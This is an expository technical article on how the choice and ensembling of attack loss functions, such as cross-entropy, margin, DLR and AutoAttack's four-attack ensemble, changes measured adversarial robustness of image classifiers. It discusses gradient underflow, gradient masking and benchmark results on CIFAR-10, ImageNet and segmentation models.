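# Automated search and ensembling over attack loss functions

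## Why does the choice of loss change measured robustness?

Automated search and ensembling over attack loss functions is a family of methods for measuring how well an image classifier withstands adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) includes a typical case from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which a network labels a picture "truck" before the change and "ship" after it. To measure robustness, an evaluator tries to build such an image from every picture in a test set and counts how often the attempt fails. The evaluator builds the images with an optimiser, which tries to maximise a function called the loss. Changing the loss while keeping the model the same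 moves the measured robustness by half a percentage point on some models and by almost forty points on others.

According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), many published defences scored well because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without making the model robust. This puts people who rely on such a model at risk because, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out, a model that looks robust under a weak attack may still be easy to fool with a better one. One response is to choose, combine or learn the loss for each model, or even for each image, instead of relying on a single hand-picked loss.

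### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

A classifier $f$ turns an image $x$ into $K$ raw scores called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The attacker may replace $x$ with any valid image whose distance from $x$, in a stated norm, is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The set of images this allows is $B(x,\epsilon)$. Most evaluations use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10 the usual cap is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The $\ell_2$ norm instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

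Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. It depends on the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, so a figure reported without $\epsilon$ means little. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$.

The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which *no* point in $B(x,\epsilon)$ fools the model. Nobody can check every point, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which allows about $10^{3780}$ images around a single photograph. The evaluator therefore runs an attack, which searches for one point that fools the model. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have missed a point that fools it.

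Every valid attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest valid figure is the most accurate. An attack is valid if the altered images stay within the budget and the model misclassifies them. Adding another valid attack can only tighten the bound.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and we usually don't know how far it lies above the true value. For a few models, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports one such model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A proof shows that at least 93.32% of test images are safe at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and the model still classified 93.96% correctly under the paper's combined attack, so the true figure lies within a 0.64-point range. In 2020, models with such proofs could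 not compete with the best unproved ones on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets, and for those unproved models the evaluator has only the upper bound.

### From counting errors to climbing a gradient

The attacker wants to maximise the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Gradient methods cannot use this loss because it is flat except for a jump at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore maximises a surrogate loss, a differentiable function intended to rise as the model gets closer to a mistake.

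The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the update is

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_s(f(x_k), y))\big),$$

where $y$ is the true class, $\ell_s$ the surrogate loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $P$ the projection that clips the result back into $B(x,\epsilon)$. The attack often starts from $x$ plus random noise. At each iteration it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction and clips. Evaluators commonly run 100 iterations, and may add restarts from other random points.

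The sign operation discards the gradient's magnitude, so a gradient of $10^{-11}$ moves the image as far as a gradient of 10, but a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move it at all.

Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's variant of PGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at preset points in the run. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. This fixes one weakness of PGD, but the evaluator still has to choose the loss.

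### Where the loss enters

Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together. All three are error rates, so accuracy is one minus the risk. The true risk is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

Now suppose the attacker had a perfect optimiser but pointed it at the surrogate. The risk would be

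$$R' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x^*), y)\big], \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell_s(f(x'), y).$$

Real optimisers are not perfect. An actual algorithm $m$, such as PGD with 100 steps, returns some other point, and the evaluator measures

$$R'' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x_m), y)\big], \qquad x_m = m(f, x, y, B, \epsilon, \ell_s).$$

Since $x_m$ is in $B(x,\epsilon)$, its error cannot exceed the maximum over that set, so $R \ge R''$. This lower bound on risk is equivalent to the earlier upper bound on robust accuracy.

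The loss affects the result twice. It fixes the gap between $R$ and $R'$, because the highest point of the surrogate may not be a misclassified point. It also affects the gap between $R'$ and $R''$, because some surfaces are easier for a given algorithm to climb than others. ($R''$ can even exceed $R'$, when an imperfect climb happens to stop at a misclassified point that a perfect one would have passed over.)

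A made-up example shows how a gap between $R$ and $R'$ can arise with the most common surrogate, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Suppose the budget allows two candidate images. On image A, the model gives the true class 0.40 and the two wrong classes 0.30 each. On image B, it gives the true class 0.45 and the wrong classes 0.50 and 0.05. The model misclassifies only B. Cross-entropy is 0.92 at A and 0.80 at B, so a perfect optimiser picks A, and the evaluation wrongly counts the original image as safe. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that maximising an upper bound on the classification error can fail to produce an adversarial example "even at optimality".

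Both kinds of failure occur on real networks. Xia and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images for one adversarially trained model (a classifier whose training data included attacked images). In one plot, maximising cross-entropy did not maximise the 0-1 loss. In another, the hand-designed loss agreed well with the 0-1 loss, but 100 steps of PGD did not reach the misclassified region.

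### Three standard losses

Most of the work on this subject builds on three formulas. The cross-entropy (CE) loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

where $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. The margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

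$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the logits in falling order. The division makes the loss indifferent to scale: multiply all logits by the same positive number and DLR does not change.

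Ties aside, the margin loss and DLR are positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. If an adversarial example exists within the budget, the global maximum of either loss is therefore positive and occurs at an adversarial example. So $R' = R$ for these two losses, and an optimiser that always found the global maximum would return the true robust accuracy. The same holds for CE with two classes, because CE then equals $\log(1 + e^{\mathrm{Margin}})$, which increases with the margin. With three or more classes, the model may correctly classify the input that maximises CE even when an adversarial example exists within the budget.

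The margin loss does not always match or beat the other losses, although in theory it should. The reason must be the gap between $R'$ and $R''$.

### What scale does to the gradient

A three-class model might give an image the logits (3, 0.5, 0), where the first class is correct. Multiplying all of the model's logits by 10 or by 100 produces two more models that make the same decision as the original on every image, so all three have the same true robust accuracy.

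| Logits | Probability missing from the true class | CE gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Margin | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0.5, 0) | 0.12 | usable | −2.5 | −0.83 |
| (30, 5, 0) | about $10^{-11}$ | true-class term is zero | −25 | −0.83 |
| (300, 50, 0) | about $10^{-109}$ | exactly zero | −250 | −0.83 |

In the second row, $p_y$ is $1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The closest 32-bit number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the computer stores $p_y$ as 1 and the factor $(p_y - 1)$ becomes zero. The wrong-class terms remain at around $10^{-11}$, and the sign operation scales them up to full-sized steps. PGD still moves, but its direction no longer takes into account how to lower the true-class logit. In the third row, the wrong-class probabilities are smaller than any positive 32-bit number, so every term is zero. The attack never leaves its starting point, which an evaluator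 can easily mistake for robustness.

The margin loss still works in all three rows under the $\ell_\infty$ update, because making the gradient ten or a hundred times larger doesn't change its signs. Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle make this loss fail too.

They also ran this test on a real CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before attacking with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. With the original logits, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

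### The floating-point evidence

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) explains this systematically. When the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest logits passes a threshold, $e^{-\Delta}$ is too small to store and the whole CE gradient vanishes. The threshold is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. The tenfold scaling above would therefore make the attack fail completely in 16-bit arithmetic. On the Atzmon model, most gaps are in the thousands.

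Their remedy, the MIFPE loss (short for minimising the impact of floating-point errors), is CE with the logits divided by their own gap first:

$$\mathrm{MIFPE}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(T z / \Delta,\; y\big), \qquad T \approx 1,$$

with $\Delta$ treated as a constant when taking the gradient. In the worked example all three rows become (1.2, 0.2, 0), and the probability missing from the true class is a comfortable 0.40. On the Atzmon model, which gets 81.30% of clean images right, 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% robust accuracy with CE and 40.06% with MIFPE. The lowest known figure, from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations, was 39.77%. So a single division recovered nearly all of a 39-point error. The margin loss did about as well, at 40.07%. DLR, for all its indifference to scale, stopped at 45.10%.

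The choice of loss also changes measured robustness when a network has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, and attacked them with APGD. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so the true robust accuracy must be zero. For one ResNet-20, measured robust accuracy at this budget was 100% with CE and 0% with the margin loss. They call their loss a modified DLR, but with two classes they had to drop the denominator, which leaves the margin. For a VGG-16, accuracy under CE rose from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every attack that the smaller one does.

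With two classes, CE and the margin have the same maximum, so the disagreement cannot come from the gap between $R$ and $R'$ and must come entirely from the attack's failure to reach that maximum. Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to the final softmax layer, where an image with a logit gap of 97.8 gave an exactly zero gradient and a similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6 gave a nonzero one. The gap of 97.8 is slightly below Yu and Xu's threshold, probably because that threshold includes the smallest 32-bit numbers, which some hardware rounds to zero. On the linear support vector machine in the same study, the two losses agreed at every budget.

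Yu and Xu also attribute CE's weakness to rounding errors in the many models whose gaps are far too small for underflow, but this claim is less secure. On TRADES, a widely used adversarially trained model, $\Delta$ stays below about 10, yet robust accuracy was 55.21% under CE and 53.22% under MIFPE, against a lowest known value of 53.08%. They argue that rounding errors grow in relative terms as an image nears the decision boundary. In support, they show that the attack works best at the scale where the relative rounding error is smallest.

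Yu and Xu also ran the attack in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and the robustness measured with plain PGD hardly changed. Going from 32 to 64 bits shrinks rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million, which should have helped if rounding were the main problem on this model. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision does not solve the problem. A simpler explanation is that dividing the logits changes the loss even in exact arithmetic. With logits (1.0, 0.9, 0), close to the boundary, cross-entropy weights the runner-up class about 2.5 times as heavily as the third class. After MIFPE's division, the logits are (10, 9, 0) and the ratio is about 8,100. MIFPE is therefore almost a margin loss near the boundary, but it still uses every logit farther away. This may well account for most of the gain on models like TRADES.

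A follow-up by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, supports the same conclusion. They derived the value of $T$ that minimises the worst-case relative error and recomputed it at every step. For two classes this gives $T \approx 1.28$, close to the original guess of 1. Measured robust accuracy fell only from 65.96% to 65.95% on one large CIFAR-10 model and did not change on TRADES, and the attack did slightly worse on two ImageNet models, so more careful arithmetic helps very little once the scale is roughly right.

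### No loss is best everywhere

If scale were the whole story, evaluators could fix it once and move on. Croce and Hein's comparison suggests otherwise. They ran APGD with each loss on dozens of published models, with 100 iterations and five restarts. Three of the CIFAR-10 models, all at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, show the pattern:

| Robust accuracy (%) by model | CE | Margin | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
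| Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | **51.52** | 51.94 | 52.65 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 61.47 | **60.48** | 60.64 |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 69.36 | 64.4 | **49.40** |

Each loss gives the lowest robust accuracy on one of the three models. The gap between losses is about one point on the first two models and twenty on the third. Averaged over the models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, DLR gave the lowest accuracy at 48.53%, followed by the margin loss at 49.46% and CE at 54.00%. Someone who picked DLR because of that average would still overstate the Engstrom model's robustness by more than a point. For models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the choice made little difference. Theory doesn't predict that CE would give the lowest accuracy on the Engstrom model, because CE is the only one of the three losses whose maximum can fail to be an adversarial example when one exists.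 On that model, CE being easier to maximize evidently mattered more than this flaw.

Croce and Hein observe that two attacks with similar robust accuracy on the same model may succeed on different images, in which case neither figure is the best available bound. AutoAttack is their fixed ensemble of four attacks. On the Zhang and Xu model, the strongest of the four left robust accuracy at 37.54%. Counting an image as broken whenever any of the four succeeded lowered it to 36.45%, or about 109 more broken images out of 10,000. Two of the four differ from the others in more than their loss, so the choice of loss does not account for all of those images.

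## What does running several losses in sequence add?

An attack ensemble runs several attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if they all fail. Suppose a model classifies ten test images correctly. PGD with the cross-entropy loss breaks images 1 to 5, and PGD with the margin loss breaks images 4 to 8. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone. Together the attacks break eight of the ten images, so robust accuracy under the ensemble is 20%.

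More generally, let $S_a$ be the set of images that the model gets wrong after attack $a$, out of $N$ test images. With $m$ attacks,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_m|}{N}.$$

This figure cannot be higher than the one from the strongest single attack. How much lower it is depends on how many of the same images the attacks break. If the margin loss had also broken images 1 to 5, the second attack would have added nothing, and if the margin loss had broken images 6 to 10, the figure would have been 0%.

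An ensemble therefore protects an evaluator who can't tell in advance which loss will fail on a given model. It also catches the occasional image that only a weaker attack breaks, but in the published tests this has mattered far less than the protection.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed ensemble from 2020, is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses it for its robustness figures.

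Two of the four attacks use APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD kept the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher loss since.

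Each move has momentum because it combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move. The attack can search the whole budget with large steps during the long first stretch, then refines the best candidate in shorter stretches. The evaluator only has to choose the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three fixed step sizes, on 43 models. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than all six versions did on 32 models with CE, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

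AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order:

1. **APGD-CE** is a single run of 100 iterations on the cross-entropy loss.
2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** makes nine runs of 100 iterations, each pushing the image towards one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. **Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that reaches a target class, treating the decision boundary as flat near the current point. It also makes nine runs of 100 iterations, and succeeds if the change it finds fits within $\epsilon$.
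4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the loss improves, for up to 5,000 queries (here, forward passes through the model).

The second attack needs a modified DLR loss. For a target class $t$ it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

With the original denominator, $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$, the loss would have zero gradient whenever the target is the class with the third-highest logit and the model still classifies the input correctly. In that case $z_y$ is the highest logit, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the loss is constant at −1. Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits avoids this.

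Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. This saves time without changing the result, because an image counts as broken after one success. In the ten-image example, the margin attack would run only on images 6 to 10, so the ensemble would need 15 attack runs instead of 20. Apart from the effect of random starts, the order changes the amount of computation but not the final figure, so it makes sense to begin with the attacks that need the least computation. The later attacks start from the original image, as *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022) points out, whereas each later attack in an attack chain starts from the image altered by the previous one.

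Because of this filtering, the number of images that a later attack breaks in a normal run is a poor measure of its strength. On the 2019 model of Carmon and colleagues, targeted FAB alone left 60.12% robust accuracy, close to the 59.54% left by targeted APGD. But the two attacks broke almost the same set of images. Adding all three other attacks to targeted APGD lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 points, which is one image in 10,000.

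### What the original test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences and compared the results with the robust accuracy reported in each model's paper. AutoAttack's estimate was lower for 48 of the 49, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's estimate was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

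They also ran each attack separately on every image. Four of the CIFAR-10 models, at budgets of about 8/255, show why they wanted different kinds of attack:

| Robust accuracy (%) by model | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
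| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

On the Pang model, APGD-CE barely worked, while two of the other attacks succeeded on every image. On the Xiao model, FAB never succeeded. That model contains a discontinuous function, which makes its gradients unreliable, and Square did best because it doesn't use gradients. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack across the 49 models. On its own, it beat the published figure for 45 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD-CE and 17 for Square, including all nine MNIST models. Targeted APGD-DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others failed almost completely on at least one model.

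The separate figures also show that the union of the attacks adds little to the best single attack. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, robust accuracy under all four attacks together was a median of 0.03 points lower than under the best single attack, and at most 2.17 points lower. So nearly all of AutoAttack's large reductions came from including at least one attack that worked on the given model.

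For defences that add randomness to the classifier, the ensemble rule has to change, because an altered image may fool the model on one pass and not on the next. For each image, Croce and Hein took the attack that fooled the model most often over five passes. They averaged 20 gradients for every APGD step and left out FAB, because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a little noise can reverse the misclassification. APGD-CE was the strongest single attack, probably because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the first mistake. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. On three of these models, it was also more than three points below the figure for the best single attack, so combining attacks added more than it usually does on models without randomness.

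AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein gave Square twice as many queries and ten restarts on the Xiao model, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, compared with 18.50% for the standard ensemble on the full test set. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and some later defences have needed tailored attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* adds that AutoAttack cannot show how close its estimate is to the lowest that known attacks could reach.

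### Are all four attacks worth running?

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoAttack with different components switched on and off, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a large adversarially trained network, APGD-CE succeeded on 28.6% of images with 196 queries per image. Adding targeted APGD raised the success rate to 32.2% and the number of queries per image to 1,440. Adding FAB and Square raised the number of queries to 6,683, but the attack succeeded on no further images. Results were much the same on two other adversarially trained models.

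On the fourth model, which used the same kind of defence as the Xiao model above, Square raised the success rate from 75.6% after the first three attacks to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full ensemble where the evaluator suspects gradient masking.

That advice saves more than three quarters of the queries, but it assumes that the evaluator already has some idea whether the model masks its gradients, which is often what the test of a new defence is supposed to find out. A sample of 1,000 images also can't reveal small gains. In Croce and Hein's test on 10,000 images, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0.24 points on two well-known adversarially trained models, and by nothing or almost nothing on many others.

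*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts further, leaving out FAB and shortening the APGD runs from 100 iterations to 40, and reports figures about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Leaving out FAB probably explains little of that gap, because it rarely breaks an image that the other attacks miss. Half a point may be harmless when every model is evaluated the same way, but it can be larger than the difference between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead automates the choice of attacks and their running times with a greedy algorithm.

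### One loss for every wrong class

Why do targeted runs do so well, when the evaluator doesn't care which wrong class the model picks? Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had given an explanation a year before AutoAttack. Their MultiTargeted attack replaces the margin loss with a separate loss for each wrong class $t$, namely $z_t - z_y$, and runs PGD on each of them in turn. For a perfect optimiser this would make no difference, since

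$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \ne y} (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \ne y} \max_{x'} (z_t - z_y).$$

It does make a difference to PGD, which climbs from wherever it starts. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has a single input and three classes. To put made-up numbers on it, let class 0 be the true class, let the attacker change the input by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 - z_0 = \delta - 1.5, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -2\delta - 1.5.$$

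The model makes a mistake only when $\delta$ is below −0.75, where it predicts class 2. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences. When $\delta$ is positive, the first difference is larger, so PGD increases $\delta$ until it reaches 1, where the margin is −0.5 and the model is still correct. Half of all random starts end this way, so two restarts succeed with probability 75%. MultiTargeted always succeeds because it uses one of its two runs to target class 2, whose loss keeps increasing as $\delta$ decreases.

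The same argument covers linear models with any number of inputs. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is linear, so it has no false peaks, while the maximum of several linear functions can have many. Gowal and colleagues prove that on a linear model with $C$ classes, $C-1$ runs of MultiTargeted always find the best attack if the set of allowed inputs is convex, as $B(x,\epsilon)$ is. In a million trials with random three-class linear models, ordinary PGD with two restarts found a mistake for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. A good classifier usually leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD may do worst on the models that evaluators most want to measure accurately.

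Real networks aren't linear, and Gowal and colleagues give examples where the margin loss does better. But adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 behave almost linearly close to a test image, while the MNIST model they tested does not. The results below fit this difference. Each row compares PGD and MultiTargeted at the same number of gradient steps. The last column counts an image as broken if PGD, MultiTargeted, or a third attack that alternates between their losses succeeds.

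| Robust accuracy (%) by model | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

On CIFAR-10, more restarts hardly helped ordinary PGD, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than PGD with hundreds of restarts. On MNIST, restarts helped more than the extra losses did.

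The choice of loss also affected a comparison between two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra blocks meant to remove adversarial noise. The networks differed in measured robustness under ordinary PGD but not under MultiTargeted.

These CIFAR-10 runs took 180,000 gradient steps per image, far more than most evaluators can run. AutoAttack's second attack follows the same plan with much less computation. On TRADES, the whole ensemble reached 53.08% robust accuracy, within 0.01 points of MultiTargeted, using at most 1,900 gradient steps and Square's 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted APGD-DLR. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. On the Zhang and Xu model, where untargeted DLR had already beaten CE by twenty points, the targeted version lowered accuracy by nearly twelve more. The targeted version had 900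 iterations against 500, but restarts alone rarely gain close to twelve points.

### A stronger single attack

An ensemble is only as good as its members, so another way to improve it is to start from a better loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the probability margin loss, which takes the margin after the softmax instead of before it:

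$$\mathrm{PM} = p_{\max} - p_y, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{PM} = p_y \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} + p_{\max} \nabla_x \log p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability. The first term of the gradient pushes the image away from the true class and the second pulls it towards the strongest rival. Without the weights $p_y$ and $p_{\max}$, the sum would be the gradient of the ordinary margin loss.

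Let $d = p_y - p_{\max}$ be the correct class's lead in probability over the strongest wrong class. Relative to that strongest wrong class, the probability margin loss gives every other wrong class $d/(1+d)$ times the weight it has under cross-entropy. This factor is close to one half when the model is very confident and falls to zero at the decision boundary. So, rather like Yu and Xu's MIFPE, the loss uses all classes when the input is far from the boundary and becomes a pure margin loss near it. Unlike MIFPE, it doesn't rescale the logits, so its gradient would vanish on the logits (300, 50, 0) from the earlier example, just as cross-entropy's does. This is unlikely to matter on ordinary adversarially trained models, whose logit gaps are small.

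The complete method, Probability Margin Attack (PMA), runs for 100 steps in two stages. For the first 25 steps it maximises only one term of the loss, either $p_{\max}$ or $-p_y$, alternating between restarts. It then maximises the whole loss. Xie and colleagues got their best results with a single run, which starts with $-p_y$ according to their formula. The gradient of $-p_y$ has the same signs as the gradient of cross-entropy, so under the $\ell_\infty$ update this run amounts to 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 steps of the new loss.

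The tests covered 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With plain PGD, the new loss gave a lower robust accuracy than CE, DLR and the margin loss on every model. Its lead over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The full PMA gave a robust accuracy within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all 29 models, and slightly below it on two, in about 3% of the running time.

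Xie and colleagues then built two kinds of ensemble on top of PMA. The first adds one other attack. On ten CIFAR-10 models, adding plain PGD with cross-entropy lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Targeted APGD worked best, lowering it by up to 0.52 points. This combination, called PMA+, gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. The margins are tiny, so the time saved is the better reason to use it.

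The second kind, the cascade, adds attacks until it contains PMA and 16 others. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, the 16 extra attacks lowered PMA's figure by only 0.10 to 0.28 points. On the tenth, which mixes the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier, they lowered it by 1.36 points, to 67.07%, and AutoAttack's figure for this model was almost a point too high. An evaluator who has tested a strong single attack on several conventional models could easily conclude that ensembles aren't worth running, and then overestimate the robustness of an unusual model.

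### A million images

Speed matters more as the test set grows. Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a set of one million web images, by removing broken links, icons and outliers from a larger collection of captioned pictures. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the test measures relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

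Under PMA, five leading ImageNet models had relative robustness above 59% on the usual ImageNet test images but below 19% on the whole of CC1M, and their ranking changed. The gap reflects the images more than the attack. Many web pictures show nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a prediction that was little more than a guess is probably easy to change.

On the million images of CC1M, PGD with cross-entropy gave robust accuracies 3.56 to 11.86 points higher than PMA did, so a poor choice of loss overstated robustness by more than it usually does on the standard test sets. Xie and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all of CC1M would take several months, so they ran it on a random sample of 10,000 images. AutoAttack gave the lowest robust accuracy for all five models, but PMA's was only 0.10 to 0.76 points higher. For one model, PMA needed 718 seconds and AutoAttack 22,328.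 The sample is enough to show that PMA comes close to AutoAttack's ensemble, and that the ensemble still succeeds on some images where PMA fails.

### When no single loss is best

Taking the worst result for each image gains more in semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel and the attacker tries to change as many labels as possible. An image can have more than 100,000 pixels. Cross-entropy does badly here because its gradient is largest for pixels the model already mislabels, so the attack focuses on those rather than on pixels that are still labeled correctly.

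*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduces three losses to correct this. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a pixel's prediction and its true label, whose gradient fades as the prediction becomes more wrong. The second is cross-entropy restricted to the pixels that the model still labels correctly, and the third adds extra weight on rare classes to the second. The paper's Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs APGD for 300 iterations on each loss and keeps the worst result for each image.

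The best loss depends on the perturbation budget. For one robust model on the Pascal-VOC image set, the Jensen–Shannon loss was stronger at 4/255, leaving 88.7% of pixels correct against 89.2% for restricted cross-entropy. At 12/255 restricted cross-entropy was stronger, leaving 31.5% against 38.6%. At 8/255 the two losses were almost equal, at 73.9% for Jensen–Shannon and 74.0% for restricted cross-entropy, but the ensemble, SEA, lowered accuracy to 71.7%. That 2.2-point gain is about as large as the biggest gain from AutoAttack's union of attacks on any CIFAR-10 model without randomness. Across all the models and budgets, SEA lowered pixel accuracy by up to 17.2 points more than SegPGD, the stronger of two earlier attacks. SEA used 900 iterations and SegPGD used 300, but the best of SEA's three losses matched or beat SegPGD in every case with 300 iterations.

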